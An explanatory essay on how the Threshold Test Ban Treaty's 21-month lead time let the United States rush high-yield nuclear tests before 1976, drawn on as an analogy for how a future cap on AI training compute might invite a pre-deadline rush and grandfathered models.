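# Rushing ahead of an agreed limit: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and caps on AI training compute

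## What are a threshold, an effective date and a grandfathered model?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits the size of underground nuclear weapon tests by the United States and the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts the full text as *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). In Article I, each country agrees not to carry out any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons "beginning March 31, 1976". Under Article IV, the treaty became binding when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification, the documents by which a state formally accepts a treaty. They did so on 11 December 1990.

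The treaty was signed in 1974 and entered into force in 1990, according to a treaty list from the U.S. Department of Defense. Accounts often give 1976 as the year of entry into force, but that is when the limit began to apply. In that year, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history of the agreement, each government separately announced that it intended to observe the limit of 150 kilotons until ratification. These announcements were the only basis for the limit for more than fourteen years. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, likens this to "provisional application", the practice of applying a treaty before it binds. He finds the outcome bizarre, since both governments accepted the limit without the exchange of test-site data that they had designed to check it.

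The treaty set its limit to start almost 21 months after signature. Larger tests remained lawful until then, and the United States planned and funded high-yield tests for those months. If a government agreed today to limit the size of AI training runs from some later date, developers would have a similar interval. Their potential gain from it would depend on what a training run leaves behind, which is in some ways more than a nuclear test does.

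### Yield and nuclear tests

Yield is the energy that a nuclear explosion releases. Engineers express it as the weight of TNT, a conventional explosive, that would release the same energy. A kiloton (kt) is 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton (Mt) is a million, so the treaty's limit of 150 kt equals 150,000 tons. Ifft puts the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kt and the Nagasaki bomb at about 21 kt. He also cites a 1971 American test in the Aleutian Islands, of a warhead for the Spartan anti-missile system, with a reported yield of "less than five megatons", which is up to about 33 times the later limit.

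Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, and foreign observers could only estimate it from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the type of rock, its water content and the path to the sensor. In an understanding reproduced by FAS, the two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

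The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* explains that states have tested nuclear weapons to develop new warhead designs and to demonstrate what they can do. A test destroys the device but provides measurements that show whether the design works and how large a yield it gives. With those measurements, a state can manufacture the weapon for years without testing it at full yield again.

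The 1974 treaty left this possibility open because its articles restrict tests but do not limit building or keeping weapons of any size. FAS credits the threshold with reducing the explosive force of new warheads, because the two countries could no longer test designs larger than a fraction of a megaton. This reasoning applies to designs that had not been tested by 31 March 1976. Either country could still produce a larger design that had passed its test by then.

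### Training compute and AI models

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs a large amount of data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations such as addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point.

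FLOP counts total operations, while a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their full rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

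A training run produces a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy, does not wear out, and can serve users for as long as someone has the chips to run it. The main difference from a nuclear test is that the developer owns a working product as soon as the run ends, whereas a state that had completed a test still had to manufacture the warheads, which took material and factory time.

Developers can also keep improving a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data) can raise a model's abilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would leave fine-tuning out of the count because in 2024, when they wrote, it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run, and because measuring a model again after every adjustment is impractical. Lawmakers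 have so far preferred to count it. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes all computation used to enhance a model before deployment, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Regulators count training compute because it helps them judge how capable a model may be before the model exists. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the total compute before a run begins, at little cost. Evading a threshold by using less compute is also unattractive, because the developer will generally get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler add that compute rises with spending, so a high threshold spares smaller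 firms.

They also concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models under a fixed threshold gradually become more capable, while cheaper chips allow more developers to exceed it. It is therefore not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold over time.

A second difficulty is that reported compute is hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that none of the existing frameworks has an independent technical means of confirming that reported totals are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that outsiders such as cloud providers could verify how much compute a customer has used, but this remains largely a possibility. The parties to the 1974 treaty were better placed to check compliance, because a large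 underground explosion registers on seismometers in other countries whether or not anyone announces it.

### Caps and trigger thresholds

A threshold is a number whose effect depends on the law that uses it. A *cap* is a threshold above which an activity is forbidden. A *trigger threshold* is one above which the activity is allowed but carries duties such as reporting or testing.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty eventually contained both kinds of threshold. The cap was 150 kt. The verification protocol that the two governments agreed in June 1990 added triggers below it. A planned yield above 35 kt gave the other side the right to inspect the site, and one above 50 kt also gave it the right to measure the yield from the shock wave in the ground near the explosion. A 60 kt test was lawful but open to inspection and measurement, while a deliberate 200 kt test was prohibited.

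The best-known thresholds in AI law trigger legal duties. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but may still train and sell it. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists published safety frameworks, assessments of catastrophic risk and transparency reports among large developers' duties. New York and Illinois have followed with laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as measures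 on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Heim and Koessler recommend broadly this use. They see compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and argue that it should not generally decide by itself which safety measures a developer must take. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. A permanent cap would rely on compute more than they think is justified.

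As of early December 2026, no known law anywhere caps training compute. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI development, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress are still redrafting their bills on frontier models. It also reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November, but the rule concerns Chinese developers' access to restricted chips in overseas data centres, not the size of training runs.

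The nearest thing to a cap is the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. As The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes it, the House version would cap training compute by barring anyone from training a system with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The EU uses the same figure, but there it requires a developer to notify the authorities, not to stop.

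When Sanders and Casar presented the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause at the top of their agenda. That makes a cap somewhat more plausible, though Lau and colleagues found it still unclear what form any federal action on AI would take.

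### Dates, exemptions and the two sources of a rush

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose that a town council votes on 1 March to ban wood-burning stoves. The bylaw becomes legally binding when the town publishes it on 15 March, and this is its *entry into force*. Nobody may install a stove or burn wood in one from 1 January of the next year. That is the *effective date*, when the rule starts to apply to what people do. The *lead time* is the interval between the agreement or announcement of a limit and its effective date, here ten months.

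The council makes one exception, which lets households keep using any stove they installed before 1 January. This is *grandfathering*, which means exempting, temporarily or permanently, what existed or had begun before a stated date, called the *cutoff date*. In this town, the cutoff date is also the effective date. In response to the exception, some residents who had planned to buy a stove in a few years buy it in October, and others who had not planned to buy one do so just in case. These purchases are part of a *pre-deadline rush*, which is activity that people bring forward, or add, because they expect a limit to apply later.

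The council could have tried to prevent this by asking the town's installers for a *standstill*, a promise to observe the ban from the day of the vote, before it legally bound them. Or it could have imposed the ban at once with a *transitional quota*, a fixed number of otherwise forbidden acts within a set period, such as 200 more installations before the end of the year.

Entry into force usually comes before the effective date. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 51 has applied since 2 August 2025. The *Article 51* page on the specialist website artificialintelligenceact.eu blurs the two with the note "Comes into force 2 August 2025". The order was reversed for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Its limit had an effective date in 1976, but the treaty entered into force in 1990. The announcements of 1976 resembled a standstill but came too late to be one, because a standstill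 would have had to begin in July 1974 and rule out the large tests of the following 21 months.

Lead time gives people a chance to rush, and grandfathering lets them keep what they gain by rushing. If the council moves the cutoff date back to 1 March but leaves the lead time unchanged, a household may still install a stove in October. It must stop using the stove in January, though, and few people would buy a stove to use it for three months. If the council instead keeps the exemption and applies the ban on the day of the vote, residents can keep their existing stoves but have no time to add more, unless they saw the vote coming.

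The 1974 treaty limited only testing, so even without a grandfathering clause it did not restrict designs already proven in earlier tests. A cap that applied only to training runs would work the same way. Any model above the cap that a developer had finished training before the cap took effect would be a *grandfathered model*, which its owner could keep using and selling.

Lawmakers who wanted to narrow the exemption would have to choose whether the cutoff applies to the start of a training run, its end or the model's release, because a run can last for months. California's law, which sets no cap, already covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a large enough model, as the National Law Review notes. Casar seems to have release in mind. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* quotes him as saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," and his bill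 would bar the deployment of advanced systems that are still unreleased when the pause begins. A developer that finished a model a week before the pause but had not released it could not put it on the market.

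## Why did the 1974 treaty wait 21 months before its limit applied?

The limit started late mainly because the American agencies that developed nuclear weapons wanted to finish a group of large tests first. Their request went into a presidential directive and then into the negotiations in Moscow. The two governments also disagreed about nuclear explosions for civil engineering. That dispute delayed ratification and is easily mistaken for the reason the limit started late.

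### Early proposals

In February 1974 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Henry Kissinger that his government was interested in a new step on nuclear testing. Kissinger was Secretary of State and Nixon's national security adviser. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 already barred the two countries from testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they could still test underground at high yields.

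Jan Lodal worked on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, he gave Kissinger four choices: a complete ban, a ban on tests above some threshold, an annual quota of tests, or a moratorium (an agreed pause in testing). He saw little benefit in any of them, and called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

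In March 1974 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt looked at the threshold ban more closely in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. They mentioned a moratorium on tests above a given size, which would have worked as a standstill, and thought it could be useful if both sides were willing and able to proceed quickly to a treaty. They also expected Britain to prefer that no ban take effect until it had finished testing its Super Antelope warhead, which would take about two more years, or less than one in a crash programme. Two years from then was March 1976, when the limit eventually applied. This may be a coincidence, since Britain does not come up in the published American papers that fixed the date.

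The Soviet government first offered a complete ban, with a moratorium while negotiators worked out the details and a right to withdraw if other nuclear states did not join. Kissinger saw this as a manoeuvre against China, which was sure to keep testing, and the United States rejected it. The Soviets then suggested a threshold. By early June, experts from both countries were drafting a treaty in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

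### The order to finish testing

That month the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and built American warheads, set out the terms they could accept. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), they asked for an effective date no earlier than July 1976, no moratorium before then, and a temporary quota of five tests a year above the threshold. These terms would have let the United States test without a new limit for two years and then carry out several more large tests after the limit began.

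The two agencies proposed setting the threshold at a seismic magnitude of 5.8 rather than at a yield. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had equated a magnitude of 5.75 with about 140 kt in hard rock, so the proposal was close to the eventual limit for tests in hard rock. It would have allowed larger explosions in softer rock, which transmits a weaker signal.

Nixon accepted a threshold ban in principle, provided that it began no earlier than 1 January 1976 and the threshold was at least 100 kt. Kissinger passed on this decision in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*. Nixon also ordered the Defense Department and the AEC to draw up a programme that would complete "all essential testing" above 100 kt by 1 January 1976, and to submit it by 19 June 1974, two weeks before he signed the treaty.

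The earliest start date for the ban was therefore also the deadline for the tests. Kissinger did not give ratification or preparations for checking compliance as a reason for the date, though governments often need time for these. The lowest threshold that Nixon would accept was 100 kt, so the programme had to cover every test that the treaty might forbid. Once the leaders agreed on 150 kt, tests between 100 and 150 kt no longer had to meet the deadline.

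### The National Security Council meeting

Later in June, Nixon met his senior advisers. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger reported that the American position was now 150 kt and that the Defense Department and the AEC had instructions to complete essential testing before January 1976.

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that several weapons programmes were unfinished and needed time for tests. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger said that three of the warheads could be completed by 1 July 1976, and that his department and the AEC therefore wanted no agreement to start before that date. After two lines that are still classified, he added that "these", apparently the warheads, "are marginal items", depending on the programme Nixon thought necessary.

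The advisers spent much of the meeting discussing which country a ban would hurt more. Schlesinger thought that in purely military terms it favoured the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles could lift heavier payloads, and the United States had kept its own payloads small by improving accuracy and getting more yield from each kilogram of warhead. He expected the treaty to block further American progress of this kind but leave Soviet designers free to catch up at lower yields.

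Fred Iklé, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that the treaty would at least stop Soviet tests at high yields. Nixon said he had never thought a test ban was any good. He supported this one because he expected Congress to hold back American weapons programmes anyway, while only an agreement would hold back Soviet ones.

Moorer then returned to the date, wanting one that gave reasonable assurance that the armed forces could test the new weapons they needed. As he remembered it, the Soviet Union had rushed to finish its testing before the 1963 treaty took effect, and he asked whether it was accelerating again. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the Soviets were preparing some tests but that he saw no evidence of acceleration. Nixon said that the United States could accelerate too. Schlesinger replied, "And we plan to do so," and added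 that the AEC would emphasise yields above the threshold.

The American government was therefore planning to rush tests through before a deadline when it had no treaty yet and no evidence that the Soviet Union had begun a rush of its own. It also did not regard the tests as vital. Schlesinger said later in the meeting that even a complete end to testing would not severely damage the United States, because accuracy and the design of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, now mattered more than better warheads.

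Schlesinger also asked for a quota of tests above the threshold. He suggested one a year for three years, far fewer than the five a year in the position paper. Kissinger had to explain to Nixon and to William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that the Soviets had proposed a different kind of quota. It would have left tests below about 5 to 10 kt unrestricted and limited the number of tests between that level and a higher threshold. The United States had rejected it as unverifiable, because a country could set off several devices at once and pass them off as one test.

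Kissinger said that a quota of tests above the threshold would make the agreement "essentially meaningless" for as long as the quota lasted. That objection applies even more strongly to the lead time, because Schlesinger's quota would have allowed three large tests in all, while the lead time allowed any number, at any yield that the testers could contain underground. Yet nobody in the published minutes complained that a late date would make the agreement meaningless. One reason may be that a quota would have been an open exception to the treaty's limit, whereas a starting date looks like a technical detail.

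Nixon's own reasoning also supported an early date. He told his advisers that the Soviets would do whatever an agreement allowed and that the Americans would do less. If he was right, a long interval without limits would favour the Soviets.

### Bargaining over the date

Early in the Moscow summit, Brezhnev accepted a 150 kt limit and gave up specific quotas, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session. He asked instead for a clause committing both countries to keep tests to a minimum. Kissinger and Gromyko discussed the effective date on the evening of 1 July.

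In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening, Gromyko asks for 1 January 1976, which he already considers a long wait. He says that waiting until 1 July would do too much damage to the agreement's authority. His objection suggests that the Americans had asked for 1 July, the date the Defense Department and the AEC wanted. Kissinger replies only that 1 January is "too complicated for us".

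They settled the date the next day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 2 July. Gromyko again proposed 1 January. Kissinger called that impossible and proposed 27 May, his birthday. Gromyko offered 1 March, and Kissinger asked for 15 April, which he called the realistic date. His only argument against early March was a joke about underground water. Gromyko then offered 31 March, and Kissinger tried once more for 15 April before agreeing. That afternoon he told the two leaders that the test ban was settled, including the date, according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974).

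Nixon's directive would have let Kissinger accept 1 January, but he refused it on both days, so the last three months of the lead time came at American insistence. The agreed date has no visible connection with any schedule of tests. Kissinger and Gromyko probably just split the difference, since it lies almost exactly halfway between Gromyko's first date of 1 January, which would have given a lead time of just under 18 months, and the agencies' date of 1 July, which would have given just under 24.

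On the evening of 3 July, Nixon described the treaty to the American public on radio and television. He gave the date the limit would take effect without explaining the delay, and called the agreement a step towards fewer nuclear explosions, in a passage reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He did not say that his government meant to speed up its large tests before then.

### Peaceful explosions

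The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Brezhnev mentioned using them to join two rivers and reach copper deposits. American officials held that nobody could distinguish the technology of such devices from weapons technology, and the State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* restated this position after the summit. A government could therefore test a large warhead and call the explosion peaceful.

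Nixon's directive dealt with this by placing peaceful explosions under the same threshold as weapon tests. At the summit Kissinger instead proposed leaving them out of the treaty, provided that neither side carried out any until they had agreed on separate rules. Brezhnev objected to the pause and offered to invite American observers.

On 1 July, Gromyko and Kissinger argued about this for most of their meeting. Gromyko feared that the United States could stall the second agreement and so stop the Soviet programme. Kissinger feared that without that agreement the Soviets could carry out forbidden tests under another name, and that the Senate would never approve such a treaty. Few explosions were at stake. Kissinger first said the Soviets had set off six above 150 kt in the previous three years, and later in the same conversation said four.

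They agreed that the treaty would promise a separate agreement without making the limit depend on it. But Kissinger warned Gromyko that the United States would not complete ratification until they had concluded the separate agreement.

Gromyko and Kissinger both treated the lead time as time for these talks. Gromyko said he could not imagine failing to reach agreement in a year and a half, and Kissinger wanted the question solved before the limit applied. Kissinger also saw a domestic advantage, since he would not need to go to the Senate until three months before the treaty took effect.

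None of this explains why the Americans originally wanted a date in 1976. The Defense Department, the AEC and Nixon had all chosen their dates in June 1974, when the United States still intended to cover peaceful explosions in the same treaty and so had no second agreement to wait for.

Events in 1976 suggest the same explanation. The talks on peaceful explosions had begun in October 1974 and went slowly. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records a later conversation with Gromyko in which Kissinger was still resisting a Soviet request for three explosions a year above 150 kt.

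The agreement was still unfinished on 31 March 1976, when the American government repeated in the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) that it would not send the treaty to the Senate without the agreement. But it also said that it expected neither side to test weapons above 150 kt while the talks continued, and that it had no plans to do so itself in the immediate future. The two governments signed the agreement, as a second treaty, on 28 May, after the limit on weapon tests had already started.

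### How far the delay was for testing

Testing is the only reason given in the published American papers for refusing any date before 1976. It probably also explains why Kissinger held out against 1 January, since Schlesinger had said that testing the three warheads would take until 1 July, although Kissinger never told Gromyko what made the earlier date so complicated. In March 1977, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980), the chiefs similarly wanted any complete test ban to start late enough for tests of key systems to be completed.

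The published papers do not identify the three warheads. Government censors removed five lines from Kissinger's summary of the weapons requirements, four from Moorer's list of unfinished programmes and two from Schlesinger's remarks about the date. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote their March memorandum partly to answer Kissinger's questions about the warhead for Trident, a new submarine-launched missile, but the published version omits their answer. The published papers therefore do not show how many tests the programmes needed, or whether an earlier date would have stopped any of them.

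Much less is known about the Soviet side. Colby reported seeing no acceleration, but his report covered only the weeks before the summit, and the United States knew little about Soviet weapons work. Lodal had admitted to Kissinger that the United States had "lost track" of Soviet warhead research after the 1963 treaty forced tests underground.

A Soviet Foreign Ministry official who took part in the talks later said that the Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons industry, had pushed for a sliding scale of permitted tests. As far as he could remember, it allowed one or two explosions above 1 Mt, three or four of 500 kt, and larger numbers at lower yields. The delegation did not pursue the idea because the Americans would not discuss such figures, the scheme would have needed closer monitoring than Moscow would accept, and a treaty that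 allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad.

His recollections are more useful as evidence of the Soviet position than of the American one. He also repeated a second-hand story that the American military had wanted a 600 kt threshold, which fits poorly with the June minutes, where Schlesinger saw little difference for the United States between 75 and 150 kt and thought the lower figure might even be better.

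The Soviet Union asked for the earlier date, which remains puzzling because it had tested more often at high yields. By the official's count, it had carried out 18 tests above 150 kt between 1969 and 1973, against seven by the United States. The official believed that both countries had by then essentially finished developing their largest warheads. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt likewise thought the Soviets had probably already tested the warheads for their new missiles. If so, Gromyko would have given up little by asking for an early date.

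He may also have wanted it for appearances, since Brezhnev had complained to Nixon that anything short of a complete ban would look like a continued arms race. The official's account describes the size of the tests the Soviet agencies wanted, but does not establish whether anyone in Moscow ordered them to finish their large tests before the limit applied, as Nixon had done in Washington.

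## What was tested before 31 March 1976, and what did it gain?

In the 21 months between the signing of the treaty and the start of its limit, the United States carried out at least twelve tests above 150 kt, seven of them in the last three months. It had carried out seven such tests in the five years from 1969 to 1973. The Soviet Union carried out five or six over the 21 months, which was close to its usual rate. The United States rushed, but there is no clear sign that the Soviet Union did. It is harder to establish what the United States gained, because the published papers do not connect the tests with particular warheads.

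### The American tests

The fullest record is the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), an official list of every American test from 1945 to 1992, including those the government kept secret at the time. Officials disclosed 204 secret tests in December 1993, according to an independent count also titled *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994), so historians can now count the tests more accurately than most observers could in 1976.

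For most tests the department publishes only a range of yields. The usual ranges in these years are less than 20 kt, 20 to 200 kt, and 200 to 1,000 kt. The treaty's limit of 150 kt falls within the middle range, so a test listed there may have been above or below the limit. The count of tests above 150 kt therefore has a lower bound, which includes only tests listed at 200 kt or more, and an upper bound, which adds every test in the middle range.

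Between 3 July 1974 and 31 March 1976 the United States carried out 44 tests. Twenty were below 20 kt, twelve were between 20 and 200 kt, and twelve were at 200 kt or more, so between 12 and 24 tests exceeded 150 kt. The table lists the tests in the two higher groups, with the depth of each device converted from feet.

| Date | Test | Yield (kt) | Depth (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 1974 | Escabosa | 20–200 | 639 |
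| 30 August 1974 | Portmanteau | 20–200 | 655 |
| 26 September 1974 | Stanyan | 20–200 | 573 |
| 28 February 1975 | Topgallant | 20–200 | 713 |
| 7 March 1975 | Cabrillo | 20–200 | 600 |
| 24 April 1975 | Edam | 20–200 | 411 |
| 30 April 1975 | Obar | 20–200 | 569 |
| 14 May 1975 | **Tybo** | 200–1,000 | 765 |
| 3 June 1975 | Stilton | 20–200 | 732 |
| 3 June 1975 | Mizzen | 20–200 | 637 |
| 19 June 1975 | **Mast** | 200–1,000 | 911 |
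| 26 June 1975 | **Camembert** | 200–1,000 | 1,312 |
| 28 October 1975 | **Kasseri** | 200–1,000 | 1,265 |
| 20 November 1975 | **Inlet** | 200–1,000 | 818 |
| 20 December 1975 | Chiberta | 20–200 | 716 |
| 3 January 1976 | **Muenster** | 200–1,000 | 1,452 |
| 4 February 1976 | Keelson | 20–200 | 639 |
| 4 February 1976 | Esrom | 20–200 | 655 |
| 12 February 1976 | **Fontina** | 200–1,000 | 1,218 |
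| 14 February 1976 | **Cheshire** | 200–500 | 1,167 |
| 9 March 1976 | **Estuary** | 200–500 | 857 |
| 14 March 1976 | **Colby** | 500–1,000 | 1,272 |
| 17 March 1976 | **Pool** | 200–500 | 881 |
| 17 March 1976 | **Strait** | 200–500 | 782 |

*American tests that were or may have been above 150 kt, 3 July 1974 to 31 March 1976. Bold type marks those that were certainly above it.*

Burial depths provide a little evidence about the doubtful cases, because testers generally bury larger devices deeper so that the rock contains the explosion. In the first three years under the limit, no test listed at 20 to 150 kt was deeper than 701 metres. Nine of the twelve doubtful tests were within that depth. The other three, Topgallant, Chiberta and Stilton, were slightly deeper, but shallower than every test that certainly exceeded 150 kt. Depth also depends on the rock and the engineers' caution, so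 it cannot establish the yield of any one test, but the depths together suggest that the true count is nearer to 12 than to 24.

Even twelve tests is a large number by earlier standards. Roland Timerbaev, the Soviet Foreign Ministry official who later described the negotiations, reports seven from 1969 to 1973, or 1.4 a year. Twelve in just under 21 months is 6.9 a year, nearly five times the earlier rate. At that earlier rate, the United States would have carried out two or three tests in those months, so nine or ten of the twelve were probably due to the approaching limit.

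Even if the count starts on the day after Almendro, the test of 6 June 1973, the rate is about 4.3 a year, three times the earlier figure. Starting there allows for a backlog. The United States had carried out no test at 200 kt or more between Almendro and the first of the twelve, so some of the twelve may have been overdue.

The tests also came late in the period. For more than ten months after the signing, no American test is known for certain to have exceeded 150 kt. Five did between May and November 1975. Seven more followed in eleven weeks in early 1976, as many as in all of 1969 to 1973. The first was Muenster on 3 January, and the last were Pool and Strait, half an hour apart on 17 March, two weeks before the limit took effect.

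All seven took place between 1 January, the date Gromyko had asked for in Moscow, and 31 March, the date Kissinger obtained. Four would have missed even the 1 March deadline that Gromyko offered. The testers might have worked faster to meet an earlier deadline, but they struggled to meet the later one. The last few weeks gained by bargaining over the date look trivial in the diplomatic record, but they probably allowed several of the largest explosions to go ahead.

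The number of US tests hardly changed, with 42 in the 20 months before the signing and 44 in the 21 months after it. Their size did change, so anyone who counted tests without looking at yields would have missed the rush. Testing then slowed, with no US test for eight weeks after 17 March and none above 20 kt until 27 July.

### Planning and money

Nixon's order to finish essential testing came without extra funding. In September 1974, a month after Gerald Ford succeeded him, the AEC asked Congress for an extra $55 million for its weapons programme and $18 million to protect nuclear material, both for the fiscal year that had begun in July. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 16609 AEC Supplemental Appropriations Authorization Bill* (1974), a file of papers on the request, describes the $55 million as a means to "expedite certain underground testing" in response to the treaty.

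The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for both houses of Congress, privately questioned the AEC's chairman, the directors of the weapons laboratories and Schlesinger. Its report contains the clearest evidence that the rush added tests as well as moving them earlier, because it described several of the high-yield tests as additional and "previously unplanned". To pay for them, the AEC had delayed or cancelled some smaller tests, and the whole programme was still smaller than in the year before. The AEC was probably only bringing the other large tests forward, since it also wanted to finish work on devices that the government had already approved for development.

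The rush also took money from other work. The AEC's plan significantly reduced advanced research at the laboratories, and the committee, which feared serious effects in later years, added $2.5 million for weapons physics, simulation, weapon safety and materials. This raised the proposed sum for weapons to $57.5 million.

In the Senate, Edward Kennedy opposed what he called an accelerated programme of weapons testing, and on 10 December he proposed an amendment to eliminate the entire $57.5 million. John Pastore, the joint committee's vice chairman, offered a compromise of $22.25 million, which Kennedy accepted. Congress passed that figure, about two-fifths of the AEC's request, in the last weeks of the year.

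The AEC told the president's budget office that it could now proceed only with the "very highest priority" weapons that needed tests above 150 kt before 31 March 1976. The AEC still recommended that Ford sign the bill. The budget office expected the AEC and the Defense Department to review the programme again and decide what the smaller sum would cover.

The cut did not prevent the rush, but it may have delayed it. Only three of the twelve large tests took place by the end of June 1975, when that fiscal year closed, and the other nine took place in the next fiscal year. Drilling may also explain part of the delay, because Muenster alone needed a shaft almost a kilometre and a half deep. The AEC ceased to exist in January 1975, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over its weapons work.

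The two fiscal years correspond to two named series of tests. Operation Bedrock ran from July 1974 to June 1975 and included Tybo, Mast and Camembert. Operation Anvil began in September 1975 and included the other nine. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 319* (1976) recorded Ford's approval of a detailed programme for Anvil's second half, Anvil II, covering January to September 1976, subject to the availability of funds.

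The memorandum is dated 2 March. By then three of the seven large tests in Anvil II had taken place, presumably under some earlier authority, and the other four followed within 15 days. The memorandum does not list the tests or mention a rush, but it shows that a committee of senior officials reviewed the programme every six months and that the president approved it. The burst of tests in early 1976 was therefore government policy, not the work of laboratories acting on their own.

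Major General Ernest Graves, who ran military applications at the AEC in 1974, recalled in a later interview that the first proposal to reach him was a threshold of 50 kt. He had the laboratories study it, and they concluded that it would seriously hamper efforts to improve designs. He credited his side with getting the threshold raised to 150 kt. He also saw a need for an accelerated series of high-yield tests, because none could be held once the limit applied.

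"We insisted that we wanted 18 months to the effective date of the treaty," he said, to complete programmes that required such tests. His figure is close but not exact. Eighteen months from the signing would have ended at the beginning of January 1976, the earliest date that Nixon's directive allowed, while the agencies' position paper had asked for July. But his account of the lead time's purpose agrees with the documents of 1974, and he stated that purpose more plainly than any of them.

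Graves added that "they" had difficulty completing the programme, which he did not describe, but that overall it was a success. He was judging it from outside, having moved to another post in 1975, before most of the large tests. An earlier edition of the department's list, also called *United States Nuclear Tests*, records one mishap from this period. In October 1975 a device named Peninsula was damaged while workers were placing it underground. It was never tested, and an explosion four years later destroyed it in place. The list does not give its intended yield, so it may not have been part of the high-yield programme.

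### What the tests were for

According to the joint committee's report, the AEC wanted to use the tests above the threshold to complete the development of devices that were already on their way to becoming weapons, make sure that one weapon in the stockpile was reliable, and examine technology that might later become important for strategic forces. The report doesn't name any warheads, and the department's list describes the purpose of all twelve large tests only as "weapons related". It lists Livermore as the design laboratory responsible for seven of them and Los Alamos for five.

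An earlier deadline would have affected these purposes differently. Without its last test, a nearly finished warhead would have gone into service with less certainty about its yield, or its designers would have had to scale it down. The armed forces would have had less confidence in the weapon already in the stockpile. The exploratory tests look most like a response to the treaty itself, because without a deadline the laboratories could have waited until someone needed the technology.

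Graves explained why designers cared so much about high yields. A warhead's weight largely determines how big and expensive its missile has to be, so if designers could halve the weight without reducing the yield, the government would save far more on the missile than it had spent on the tests. This is a reasonable argument for testing in general, but it does not show that the tests of 1975 and 1976 produced such savings, and Graves gave no example of one that did.

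In June 1974 Schlesinger played down the need for more testing, but in September he told the joint committee that the country would be "unduly constrained" if it gave up the extra tests. He may have changed his mind about their value. The different audiences probably also influenced what he said, since in June he was advising on a treaty and in September he was asking for money.

The United States certainly gained measurements of how its designs performed above 150 kt. We can't tell how much these added to American forces without knowing which designs succeeded and which of those went into production. The published evidence supports the claim that the government used the lead time heavily, but gives much weaker support for the claim that the government needed it.

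### The Soviet tests

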